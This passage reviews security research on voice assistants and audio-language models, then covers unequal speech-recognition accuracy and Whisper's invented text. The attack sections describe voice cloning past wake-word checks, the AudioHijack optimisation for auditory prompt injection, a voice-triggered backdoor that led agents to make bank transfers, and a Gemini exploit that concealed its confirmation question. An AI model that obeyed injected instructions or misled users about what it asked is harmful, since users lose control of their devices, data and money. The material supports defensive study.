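Wang and colleagues identified four gaps between published attacks and practical ones. Attackers usually need either the model's parameters or too many queries. The altered audio degrades between the loudspeaker and the microphone, and changes strong enough to survive this are easier to hear. Defences such as filtering can also remove the changes. The study measured how much these gaps matter by repeating published attacks on current services and assistants, but it didn't propose an attack that closes them.

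The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded. The garbled commands come from a 2016 paper by Carlini, Mishra and colleagues. SMACK is a newer attack that changes the rhythm and intonation of speech without adding noise.

| Attack | Amazon service | Google service | Microsoft service | Google Home | Echo | Cortana | Siri | Bixby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed on DeepSpeech | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
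| Devil's Whisper | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Garbled commands | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SMACK | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Devil's Whisper still fooled two of the three services completely, yet no device carried out its commands. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if each attempt still had a one-in-three chance of working, ten in a row would fail less than 2% of the time. To check whether the music was drowning out the command, the researchers mixed an ordinary spoken command into the same music at the same power. The recognisers correctly identified the command in every recording, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the devices' processing removes the hidden change before recognition. The result for Siri is hard to reconcile with the earlier suspicion that Apple had made it ignore speech over music.

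The retest can't show how much the products themselves improved, because Wang and colleagues made new audio and used a different room and loudspeaker, all of which affect over-the-air attacks. Some of the resistance is also inconvenient for owners, since an assistant that resists many noisy attacks by ignoring noisy speech will miss some genuine commands. With noise at about a third of the energy of the speech, Siri recognised only 20% of genuine wake-up calls, Bixby none, and Google's assistant 70%.

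SMACK did best on devices, but it can only turn a phrase into one that sounds similar. In one example, "typhoon is coming" became "an iPhone is coming", which Bixby then corrected. People could still partly understand the garbled commands. With either method, an attacker would have difficulty giving an unrelated command without someone in the room noticing.

### Speakers that obey themselves and cloned voices

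An attacker who doesn't mind being heard can avoid the problem of transfer by using ordinary speech, which recognisers are built to understand. In *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022), an Echo obeyed spoken commands from its own loudspeaker, so the attacker didn't need a second speaker in the room. The attack depends on the owner being out or not paying attention, because anyone at home could hear the commands.

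Voice matching is the main obstacle to attacks that use ordinary spoken commands. *Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants* (Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues, 2026) tested it on an Apple HomePod Mini, an Amazon Echo Show 5 and a Google Home Mini in a quiet living room.

With no voice registered, the Echo bought something on Amazon and gave out the owner's home address. The Google speaker revealed personal information about the owner and the owner's contacts, while the HomePod refused every sensitive request. After the researchers registered a voice, all three devices refused sensitive requests spoken entirely by another person. They also refused those made in generic synthetic voices, and the HomePod ignored even requests for music in those voices.

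But all three checked only the wake word, so an attacker has to imitate only one or two words. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap in Siri in 2017.

The team cloned the owner's voice from speech that didn't include the wake words, using four widely available tools. All four clones fooled the Echo, three fooled the Google speaker and one fooled the HomePod. After accepting that clone, the HomePod answered "Who am I?" with "you sound like" the owner instead of "you are", which suggests a less certain match. Recordings of the owner's real voice fooled all three devices, although the HomePod rejected them until the researchers made a simple change to the playback.

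The HomePod also requires the owner's iPhone to be nearby for calls and messages, and the phone can ask for a face scan or passcode. The researchers removed this safeguard for some tests, so a cloned wake word alone would achieve less in a real home than it did in those tests. The Echo, by contrast, let a stranger in the room ask it to learn a new voice and then use that voice for commands.

These results cover one owner's voice in one quiet room, and the study reports only a yes or no for each device, which can hide rare successes. In a longer series of 100 attempts with two cloned voices, on a device that the study doesn't name, 3 succeeded, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

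In 2023, Wang and colleagues found stronger protection on phones. Voice clones made from a short sample woke neither Siri nor Bixby, and at least half of the best clones, which took more than 20 recordings of set phrases to make, also failed. The researchers also tried adversarial audio against voice matching, and all ten samples from each of two substitute models failed on Google's assistant, Siri and Bixby. The newer study used different devices, so the two studies don't show whether voice matching got weaker. Cloning did get easier, though. One tool in the 2026 tests needed only 14 seconds of speech to fool the Echo and the Google speaker.

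### Fixes and outdated results

There is little evidence that manufacturers fixed particular flaws. Yuan and colleagues notified iFLYTEK, and Chen and colleagues notified the makers of the assistants they attacked, but both teams were still waiting for replies when they published. A 2019 change to Siri stopped a set of working attacks, but Apple may have made it for another reason. Chen and colleagues note that even a small model update can break adversarial audio. An attacker with access to the updated service could then train a new imitation of its model and try again.

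An update is less likely to stop an attack that uses ordinary speech, because the recogniser still has to process its owner's speech. The gap in voice matching has lasted from 2017 to the 2026 study because assistants are designed to check the voice only on the wake word and accept whatever follows. Checking the whole command would close the gap but might reject more genuine requests. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues recommend adding a detector for synthetic speech. People would be little help as a backup, since listeners in their online test told human from synthetic voices only 57% of the time.

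Amazon and Apple have since rebuilt their assistants as Alexa+ and the new Siri. The success rates from 2019 and 2023 apply to the older versions, and the HomePod in the 2026 study ran software from 2023. The rates for Google's and Microsoft's transcription services likewise apply to those services as they were when tested.

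## Attacks on assistants built on audio-language models

An attacker who wants to misuse an older voice assistant has to get a command into the transcript. In a newer assistant, one audio-language model processes the sound, composes the response and calls tools, so an attacker who alters a recording can try to control what the assistant does with that recording.

### Data that works as an instruction

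When a user asks an assistant to summarise a podcast, the model processes the request and the podcast as one sequence. If a voice in the podcast asks for an email to be sent, nothing in that sequence reliably distinguishes this from a request by the user.

Most research on attacking these models has concerned jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Chen and colleagues compared nine earlier attacks with their own, and eight of the nine were jailbreaks. The other, from 2023, was an auditory prompt injection. It used sound to plant instructions in two models, but the changes to the sound were easy to hear.

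A jailbreak mostly gives the attacker text that the model should have refused to write, whereas auditory prompt injection makes the assistant act against its user's interests. The resulting action may look harmless. Sending an email or declining to transcribe a file breaks no safety rule, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to prevent these injections.

### How AudioHijack works

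Chen and colleagues presented their attack, AudioHijack, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They assume an attacker who has the model's parameters and can alter a recording before it reaches the assistant. The attacker might post a video online, join a meeting that an assistant is recording, or send a file to an agent that opens attachments automatically.

An attacker could simply mix a spoken order into the recording, but the user might hear it, and some models don't follow spoken instructions. AudioHijack instead makes the model begin its response with text the attacker has chosen. If $x$ is the original recording, $\hat{x}$ the altered one, $c$ the user's request and $r$ the attacker's text, the attack looks for

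$$\min_{\hat{x}} \; L\big(M(\hat{x}, c),\, r\big) \quad \text{with } \hat{x} \text{ close to } x$$

$M$ is the model and $L$ is its loss on the attacker's text, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. In their attack, the target was a transcript and the altered recording was the model's only input. Here the target might be "OK, search for" followed by a topic. After writing those words, the model is likely to continue with a matching tool call.

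The first obstacle is that some models turn sound into tokens, which leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. For each slice of sound, such a model picks the nearest entry in a fixed list. Suppose the list has entries at 0 and 1, and a slice has the value 0.30. The model picks 0, and it still picks 0 if the attacker raises the value to 0.31. Nothing downstream changes, so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. When AudioHijack calculates the gradient, it replaces the single choice with a mixture of entries, weighted towards the nearer ones. Moving from 0.30 to 0.31 then shifts the weights slightly, so the attacker can work out which way to adjust the sound. The model still uses the single nearest entry when it produces its response.

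The attacker also doesn't know what the user will ask. Audio computed for one request often failed with another, and Chen and colleagues traced this to attention, the learned weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In failed attacks, the user's request received most of the weight. They therefore optimised each recording for 100 different requests at once and added a penalty:

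$$L_{\text{att}} = \max\{\kappa - W,\, 0\}$$

$W$ is the average attention weight on the recording and $\kappa$ is a minimum set by the attacker. The penalty is zero when $W$ is at least $\kappa$ and grows as $W$ falls below it.

In a test on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, attacks computed for a single request caused the intended misbehaviour on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the misbehaviour. Attacks computed for many requests succeeded more than 77% of the time. The penalty raised the success rate of these attacks by 1 to 14 percentage points, so the variety of requests seems to have mattered more than the penalty.

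AudioHijack's third idea is to make its changes to the recording sound like reverberation. It passes short stretches of the recording through filters that resemble the echo of a real room, so the result sounds as if it was recorded in a more reverberant place. Added noise tends to sound electronic. For speech, the remaining distortion was about 29 decibels quieter than the recording, compared with 22 decibels for an attack that added noise under a similar penalty.

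That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Chen and colleagues measured the distortion against a version of the recording that already had ordinary echo. They also used only computed measures of sound quality and ran no listening test, so their title's claim that the attack is imperceptible is a prediction. Still, a user who has never heard the original would have little reason to find an echo suspicious.

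### Thirteen models and six misbehaviours

Chen and colleagues tried to make models do six things: claim they couldn't process the audio, refuse the request, state a falsehood, pass on a phishing link, adopt a persona such as a pirate, or use a tool without permission. They tested the first five on 13 models and the last on the three that could use tools. They tested each altered recording with 100 requests they hadn't used in the optimisation.

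The average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%. On the three models with tools, a web search was the easiest action to trigger, at 96%. The hardest, at 79%, was a two-step task that required listing the user's calendar events and then emailing them to the attacker. A tool call counted as a success only if the model used the right tool with the right details. For the other five misbehaviours, three language models judged the responses, and the averages were between 84% and 94%.

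Voxtral-Mini completed the calendar theft in only 59% of attempts because it often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email. Two other models sometimes stated the attacker's false claim and then corrected it in a later response.

Attacks on SpeechGPT succeeded 15% to 42% of the time, much less often than attacks on the other models. SpeechGPT has only 1,000 audio tokens, whereas the other two models that rely on tokens have more than 16,300 each. With so few tokens, many small changes to the sound don't change the tokens, and the attacker has less control over the changes that do. SpeechGPT's resistance is probably a side effect of this design. Other developers may not want to copy it, since a small set of tokens also keeps less detail of the sound for ordinary tasks.

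The attack becomes less reliable as recordings get longer. When the team altered 15 seconds of a one-minute recording, the smallest model responded 97% of the time that it couldn't process the audio. In a ten-minute recording, the rate fell to 58%, but altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%. The team tested the effect of length only on this model and this misbehaviour, so attacks that aim to trigger a complicated action might become unreliable in shorter recordings.

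### Microsoft and Mistral agents

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on commercial services by sending altered recordings to one voice agent from Microsoft and two from Mistral. The table shows how often the attack caused the intended misbehavior in each agent.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't process audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
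| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

Microsoft and Mistral have published versions of the first two models, and the team computed the audio on those. For Voxtral Small, the team reused the audio made for Voxtral Mini. The two Voxtral models process sound the same way but have different language models, which explains the lower rates for Voxtral Small. The phishing link probably did worst because one wrong character makes a link useless.

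These rates are higher than an attacker should expect from a fresh recording, because for each misbehaviour the team sent only 50 cases that had already succeeded on its own copy of the model. The researchers also defined the agents' tools themselves, so no real inbox or calendar was at risk. A finished product might have asked for confirmation or restricted the tools. The researchers reported the attack to both companies.

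The attack has two larger limits. It needs an open model closely related to the target, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between model families remains poor. They also supplied every recording as a file, which is realistic for a video or an email attachment but gives little evidence of whether the attack would work when played from a loudspeaker across the room.

### Asking the model to protect itself

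One defence is to warn the model. Chen and colleagues wrote a prompt that explained auditory prompt injection, gave a harmless and a malicious example, and told the model to ignore injected instructions. For four of the six misbehaviours, the attack's success rate fell by less than seven percentage points. The attacker hadn't prepared for the warning, so this was an easy test for the defence.

They then asked the model to compare its own response with the user's request and report any sign of injected instructions. This check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary responses. It did better when the response was openly malicious, but caught almost none of the attacks that made the model refuse or claim that it couldn't process the audio, because those responses look like normal failures.

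Both defences depend on the model that the audio has already misled. External checks didn't necessarily do better. WaveGuard, which works well against some attacks on speech recognisers, was little better than guessing against attacks on audio-language models, but a detector that examined the model's attention weights was much more accurate.

### Noise and speech played aloud

An attack played through a loudspeaker has to work even after the room distorts the sound. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tested this on Qwen2-Audio, an open model whose parameters they used to compute the noise. They tried to make the model output "Hey Qwen" with a few seconds of noise, alone or followed by an order to delete calendar events or send money. When they supplied the noise as a file, it worked every time.

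They then played noise from a laptop, recorded it on a phone and gave the recording to the model. Noise computed without allowing for playback never worked, and allowing for time shifts and background noise during the optimisation didn't help. The success rate reached 70% when the researchers allowed for time shifts and removed random frequency bands, and 100% when they used all three methods. Removing frequency bands makes the noise less dependent on any one part of the spectrum, which a loudspeaker or microphone may distort.

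Each of these rates comes from only ten responses, and a success meant that the model wrote the phrase, not that an assistant woke up or made a payment. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a real product would have a wake-word detector and perhaps a password for payments. The attacker's noise also played without a user speaking over it. The results show that computed noise played over the air can control this model's output, which is only one necessary part of a real attack.

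Instructing the model to ignore background noise didn't help, as it still wrote "Hey Qwen" every time. Processing the sound before it reached the model was more effective. Compressing the phone recording with a neural network blocked the attack at every setting, and changing the sampling rate by a fifth or more also blocked it. Noise reduction worked only at full strength. The researchers expect attackers to adapt to such defences, since the noise withstood time shifts once the optimisation accounted for them.

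The aim of a second experiment was only to spoil the model's transcripts of other people's speech. When the audio was supplied as files, the computed noise at the louder of two levels changed 55 words per hundred compared with the transcript of clean speech, while random noise of similar loudness changed 21.

An attacker without access to any model can use ordinary speech instead of computed noise. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, laid a malicious spoken instruction over a user's request and tested 11 audio models with simulated tools. They disguised the instruction in ten ways, such as translating, speeding up or distorting it. They also worded it to resemble a system update, so the model would treat it as the latest task.

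On average, the models followed the malicious instruction in 49% of cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest, 27%. But Flash-Lite completed only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so its apparent resistance may just reflect weaker ability. Ability doesn't fully determine the risk, though, since Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed ordinary requests as reliably as Gemini 3 Pro but followed the malicious instruction in only 45% of cases.

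Success depended heavily on the disguise, with foreign-language instructions working 72% of the time and whispered ones 6%. Louder or longer interference tends to drown out the user's request, which can reveal the attack. Across all attacks, the models completed the user's task 25% of the time, down from 76%.

Liu and colleagues also tested a commercial phone running the Doubao assistant with 20 volunteers from their laboratory. Inaudible ultrasonic commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. In one demonstration, the phone shared its user's live location and texted the attacker the link. Microphones' old vulnerability to ultrasound thus gives attackers access to a newer assistant that can carry out several steps across different apps.

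As a defence, the team separated the overlapping voices, checked whether they belonged to the same person and looked for a meaningful instruction in the second voice. This reduced the attack's average success rate from 49% to 14%. It also raised false alarms in 14% of harmless tests with cafeteria noise and 35% of those with meeting noise, where several people talk at once. An attacker with a good clone of the user's voice might bypass it.

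### A backdoor triggered by one voice

All of these attacks require the attacker to supply a sound, but if the attacker has already tampered with the model, the victim's own voice may be enough to trigger the attack. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London, describes a backdoor of this kind, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only under a chosen condition. The team assumes that the attacker has some public recordings of the victim and can fine-tune the model, perhaps as a malicious employee or through a compromised supplier.

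A recogniser should produce the same transcript whoever is speaking, but its internal representations still contain information about the voice. The researchers first trained the model to tell 251 speakers apart. They then trained it to produce the attacker's output for the victim's voice and correct transcripts for everyone else. The victim's training data was two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning tool. They tested the model on real recordings from other occasions.

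The main target was the actress Judi Dench, and the first task was to replace whatever she said with "I am hacked". The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Model | Success on Dench's voice | Misfires on other voices |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper (medium) | 90.2% | 1.7% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% |

Whisper and Parakeet are speech recognisers, and the two Qwen models are audio-language models. The misfire rates in the table come from recordings of other celebrities. On a separate collection of speech, the Qwen models wrote "I am hacked" for 26% and 19% of recordings, which any user would notice. Whisper never did so, but its word error rate on that collection rose from 6.69% to 13.24%.

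Four other actors were harder targets, with average success rates on Whisper between 50% and 68%. The results also varied between training runs, and a single attempt could miss even the Dench average by a wide margin (Zorz, 2026, *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000*). Background noise reduced the rate for Dench's voice only to 81%, but limiting the sound to telephone frequencies reduced it to 53%.

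A subtler version of the attack reversed the meaning of a sentence by adding or removing "not". This is harder because the right change depends on what the victim says. The attack worked on 35% of suitable recordings, but only 13% without the first stage of training.

Krčo and colleagues then trained the models to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the victim's transcript. Whisper did this for 93% of Dench's recordings and 1.7% of other people's. The team passed transcripts containing the added request to four agents in a simulated bank. Claude Haiku made the transfer 48% of the time, GPT-4o 57%, Claude Sonnet 71% and Claude Opus 82%. The highest rate was 94.8%, for GPT-4o with transcripts from the smaller Qwen model, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 87.5%.

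These percentages cover only transcripts that already contained the request. If the tested transcripts were typical, Opus would have made a transfer for about 77% of Dench's recordings and Haiku for 45%. The agents had little chance of detecting the fraud, because the transcript arrived as the user's own message. Requiring separate confirmation for every transfer would probably have helped more than using a better agent.

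The backdoor shows that a separate transcript isn't always a safeguard. A reader can see the added request in the transcript but not what triggered it, and an automated system may act on the request before anyone reads the transcript.

Retraining on clean speech almost eliminated the Whisper backdoor. In tests with two of the other actors' voices, the success rate fell from 55% and 66% to no more than 2.3%, even when the new data didn't include the victim. An organisation that fine-tunes a public recogniser for its own use may therefore remove such a backdoor without knowing it was there. The main risk is to people who use a tampered model as they received it.

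The backdoor was harder to remove from the smaller Qwen model. After the model was retrained on European Parliament speeches, the backdoor still worked 19% of the time for one voice and 46% for the other. It disappeared for both voices only when the retraining data included the victim's speech, which a defender would add deliberately only after guessing whose voice was the trigger. Disguising the speaker's voice before transcription also sharply reduced the success rate, until the researchers added disguised speech to the backdoor's training data.

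### Gemini and the question it didn't read aloud

An attacker can also exploit the difference between what an assistant writes and what it says. One such flaw, found by Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, was in Google's Gemini on Android phones, where the assistant can read out notifications from WhatsApp, Slack and other messaging apps. The attack depends on the user listening without looking at the screen, but it isn't auditory prompt injection, because it begins with text in a message.

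Google had already strengthened Gemini after SafeBreach planted instructions in calendar invitations. When Yair hid an instruction to open a window the next time the user said "yes", Gemini refused every time. If Gemini first asked whether to open the window, however, a "yes" worked. Yair inferred that Google's check compared the user's answer with Gemini's last response. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes how the new attack satisfied that check:

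1. The attacker sent the victim a message that contained instructions for Gemini.
2. The victim asked Gemini to read out the notifications, and Gemini followed the instructions.
3. Gemini wrote "Do you want to open the window?" as the text of a link, which its speech software didn't read aloud. Aloud, it said that there had been an error and asked whether the user was still there.
4. The victim said "yes", and the check accepted this as permission to open the window.

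In another version, Gemini did read the question aloud, but in Chinese, and then asked something harmless in English. A victim who didn't understand Chinese would probably think the Chinese was a glitch.

In demonstrations, the method opened smart windows and made a phone join a Zoom call and stream video. It also planted a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a daily task to read out the victim's messages. A false memory is tied to the user's account, so it can affect later conversations and other devices.

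Unlike the Portland family, who apparently missed Alexa's questions, the user here answered one, but the software treated the answer as a reply to a different question. For a risky action, the assistant could generate the spoken question from the tool call, so that text in a message couldn't replace the question.

SafeBreach reported the flaw on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its content classifier, which looks for malicious text, had stopped the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the method outside the research. The fix runs on Google's servers, so users didn't need to install an update. They can stop Gemini from reading notifications by disconnecting its Utilities app or withdrawing the Google app's permission to read them.

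## Errors without an attacker: unequal accuracy and invented text

Speech recognition systems also fail when nobody attacks them. Their error rates differ widely between groups of speakers, and some systems write whole sentences that nobody said.

### Black and white speakers in 2020

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The Black speakers came from Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina. The white speakers came from two parts of California.

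Age and gender also affect accuracy, so the team selected recordings that gave both groups a similar mix of ages, genders and clip lengths. This left 2,141 clips per group, with an average length of 17 seconds. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. The rate was highest for Black men, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

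The averages understate how much less useful the recognisers were for Black speakers. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, the recognisers failed on 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

Recognisers of that period generally combined an acoustic model, which learns from recordings, with a language model, which learns from text. Either could have caused the gap. The team first checked vocabulary and found that the recognisers knew at least 98% of the words that each group used. It then measured how predictable each group's sentences were, using a quantity called perplexity:

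$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the words and $P$ is the probability that the language model assigns to each word given the words before it. If a model gave every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

The companies' language models were secret, so the team used three public ones. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better than the white speakers'. GPT-2, for example, had a perplexity of 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers, probably in part because the Black speakers used fewer different words. But the models predicted some features of African American Vernacular English poorly, a dialect that many of the Black speakers used to some degree. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with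 67 for "he's a pastor".

Koenecke and colleagues also found 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. The five recognisers' average error rate was about 19% for the Black speakers and 10% for the white speakers. Since the words were identical, the team concluded that the acoustic models were the main cause of the gap, probably because their training data included too little speech by Black people.

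Recording quality could also explain this result, since the Princeville interviews were on cassette tape, but the error rate was also high in Washington, where the recordings were digital. In Rochester, where the speakers used the fewest dialect features, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. This suggests that the dialect itself led to recognition errors.

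The test with identical phrases leaves out most sentences in which the two groups' grammar differs, so it can't show that these differences don't cause errors. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes later work by Martin and Tang, who found that recognisers fail on the habitual "be", as in "she be working" for "she usually works".

### Accents and dialects in newer systems

The 2020 study compared Black speakers in the East with white speakers in California, so regional accents could have contributed to the gap. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using only speakers from the Pacific Northwest, who all read words from the same list. It tested four companies' recognisers in 2022. The average word error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 23% for Chicano speakers and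 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people.

The gap varied by company. Google's recogniser had error rates of 26% for African American speakers and 16% for white speakers, but IBM's had 21% for both. Errors often coincided with particular pronunciations, such as a clear difference between the vowels in "cot" and "caught". This supports the acoustic explanation, but with only four speakers in each group, one unusual voice could noticeably change an average.

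*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger models and more data close such gaps, using 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, including models from Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. For each of eight sets of recordings, it compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between standard southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American and Vietnamese-accented English.

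The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, even the model that did best on Vietnamese-accented English had a gap of 10 points. Some newer systems were as much as 65 points worse than earlier ones for a particular accent. With only 16 systems, a moderate improvement could go undetected, and choosing the worst accent in each set makes the gaps larger than most speakers would experience. Some developers also wanted to cover more languages or publish an open copy of an existing model, and didn't aim for the highest accuracy in English.

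Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers use. In the technical reports on these systems, only 12 of 61 evaluations considered accents, while mainstream American English was always included. A developer who adds a new feature will notice if accuracy on American English falls, but may not notice a much larger fall for speakers with a Vietnamese accent.

Many recent recognisers use a large language model as their decoder. These models learn mostly from standard written English, so they might "correct" other dialects and widen the accuracy gap. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine open models in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*. In one of their datasets, Americans from seven ethnic groups read the same sentences. The table shows word error rates for six of the models. The first three are versions of Whisper, and the others use a large language model.

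| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Group with the lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 4.6% |
| Whisper medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| Granite Speech 8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.3% |

Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine models. Ginjala and colleagues still conclude that large language models don't amplify racial bias, because Granite had the smallest ratio between the highest and lowest groups' error rates, apart from an older model that did badly for everyone.

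That conclusion depends on the measure. Black speakers' error rate was 1.1 to 1.8 times that of white speakers with Whisper, and 1.3 to 3.7 times with the five models that use a large language model. The wider ratios come mainly from very low error rates for white speakers. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B was more accurate than Whisper large-v3 for every ethnic group, even though its gap between Black and white speakers was much wider. These rates are also lower than those from 2020, but sentences read aloud are much easier to transcribe than interviews, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

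Age had no consistent effect. Speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group with Whisper large-v3, at 11.4%, and the lowest with Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, at 2.8%. Men had higher error rates than women in this collection but nearly the same rates in another. An audit of one model on one set of recordings therefore does not reliably predict who will have trouble with a different product.

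### Speech disabilities

Severe speech disabilities affect accuracy much more than differences between accents do. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested eight commercial services on speakers with dysarthria, which is difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech. For mild dysarthria, the leading services had word error rates of about 1% to 2%, close to their results for typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every service had an error rate above 51%. The general-purpose models in the test, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than dedicated recognisers on severe cases, at least with default settings.

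One remedy is to train a recogniser further on recordings of the person who will use it. Google's Project Euphonia showed that this can greatly reduce errors, according to *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026). But Euphonia's published tools are for developers and rely on Google's cloud services by default. In the 2026 study, a researcher with a speech disability customised a recogniser and documented the steps so that others could repeat them without a research team.

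The correct transcript of stuttered speech can depend on how it will be used. If someone says "I w-w-want tea", a voice assistant needs "I want tea", but a speech therapist may need every repetition. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) argues that researchers should test for both. Its review of recent work from the main speech conferences found only one paper that did. A recogniser that silently removes repetitions can therefore score well and still be unsuitable for a clinic.

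### Apple's dictation error

In February 2025, iPhone users posted videos in which they dictated the word "racist" and saw "Trump" appear briefly before the phone corrected it. Apple told AP (2025) that it was aware of a problem with the speech recognition model behind Dictation and was releasing a fix that day. The company said the model might show words with some "phonetic overlap" before showing the right one, and that other words containing an "r" also triggered the error.

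Reporters at The New York Times reproduced the error, as did Engadget in *iPhones are briefly changing 'racist' to 'Trump'*, but AP could not a day after it emerged. John Burkey, a former member of Apple's Siri team, told the Times, "This smells like a serious prank," and wondered whether someone had changed the data or the code. He said the problem seemed to begin after an update to Apple's servers, according to BET's *Apple Fixes AI Speech-to-Text Error That Linked ‘Racist’ to ‘Trump’*.

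*Phonetic Overlap* (2025), a blog post that collects several reports, gives evidence for and against Apple's account. "Rampage" also triggered the error, and "racist" sometimes appeared first as "Rhett" or "Rouch". Both fit the account, since a system that transcribes live has to guess a word from its first sounds and then revise the guess. But "Trump" and "racist" share little more than an "r", so similar sounds alone don't explain why "Trump" appeared. An unusual training dataset or a deliberate change could have made "Trump" too likely as a first guess. Neither Apple's statement nor the demonstrations show which it was.

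### Sentences nobody said

Readers can often spot an ordinary recognition error. Someone who sees "orchestra violence" in a transcript can guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins". But a hallucination, which is fluent text that corresponds to nothing in the recording, may look as reliable as the correct sentences around it.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for hallucinations, or invented text, in transcripts of interviews with 437 Americans. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were a control group. The team cut the interviews into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text often changed from one run to the next, so the team checked by hand the clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than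 the person had said.

In one clip, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed it twice, each time getting the words slightly wrong and then adding a recipe instruction. The first was about combining softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second was about dipping sticks in egg wash.

The team found hallucinations in 187 clips (1.4%). Across both runs, 312 of about 26,000 transcripts (1.2%) contained invented text. The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses hallucinations that are the same in both runs.

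Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the transcripts with invented text as harmful. About 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained invented names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% contained phrases that suggested a false source, such as a website address or a presenter's sign-off. When one speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". The harmful category is broad enough to include "Thank you for watching!" at the end of a story about Cinderella, which would confuse most readers but do them little harm.

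Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the control group. The difference remained among people similar in age, education and other characteristics. People with aphasia pause more, and on average 41% of the length of their clips contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the control group.

Long pauses were modestly associated with hallucinations. Among people with aphasia, the share of time without speech was 42.4% in clips with hallucinations and 40.6% in the others. In the team's statistical model, with everything else equal, raising this share from 15% to 41% increases the odds of a hallucination by about 28%, and ten additional spoken words increase the odds by about 75%. Pauses therefore seem to be one of several causes.

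### Why a decoder invents text

Koenecke and colleagues proposed that Whisper invents text because its decoder works like a language model and sometimes has only background noise to work from. Bayes' rule shows how its two sources of evidence, the sound and the text so far, should combine:

$$p(w \mid \text{text}, A) \propto p(w \mid \text{text}) \times p(A \mid w, \text{text})$$

The first factor is how likely the token $w$ is given the text alone. The second is how well the sound $A$ fits that token. Whisper doesn't calculate the two factors separately, but its predictions reflect both.

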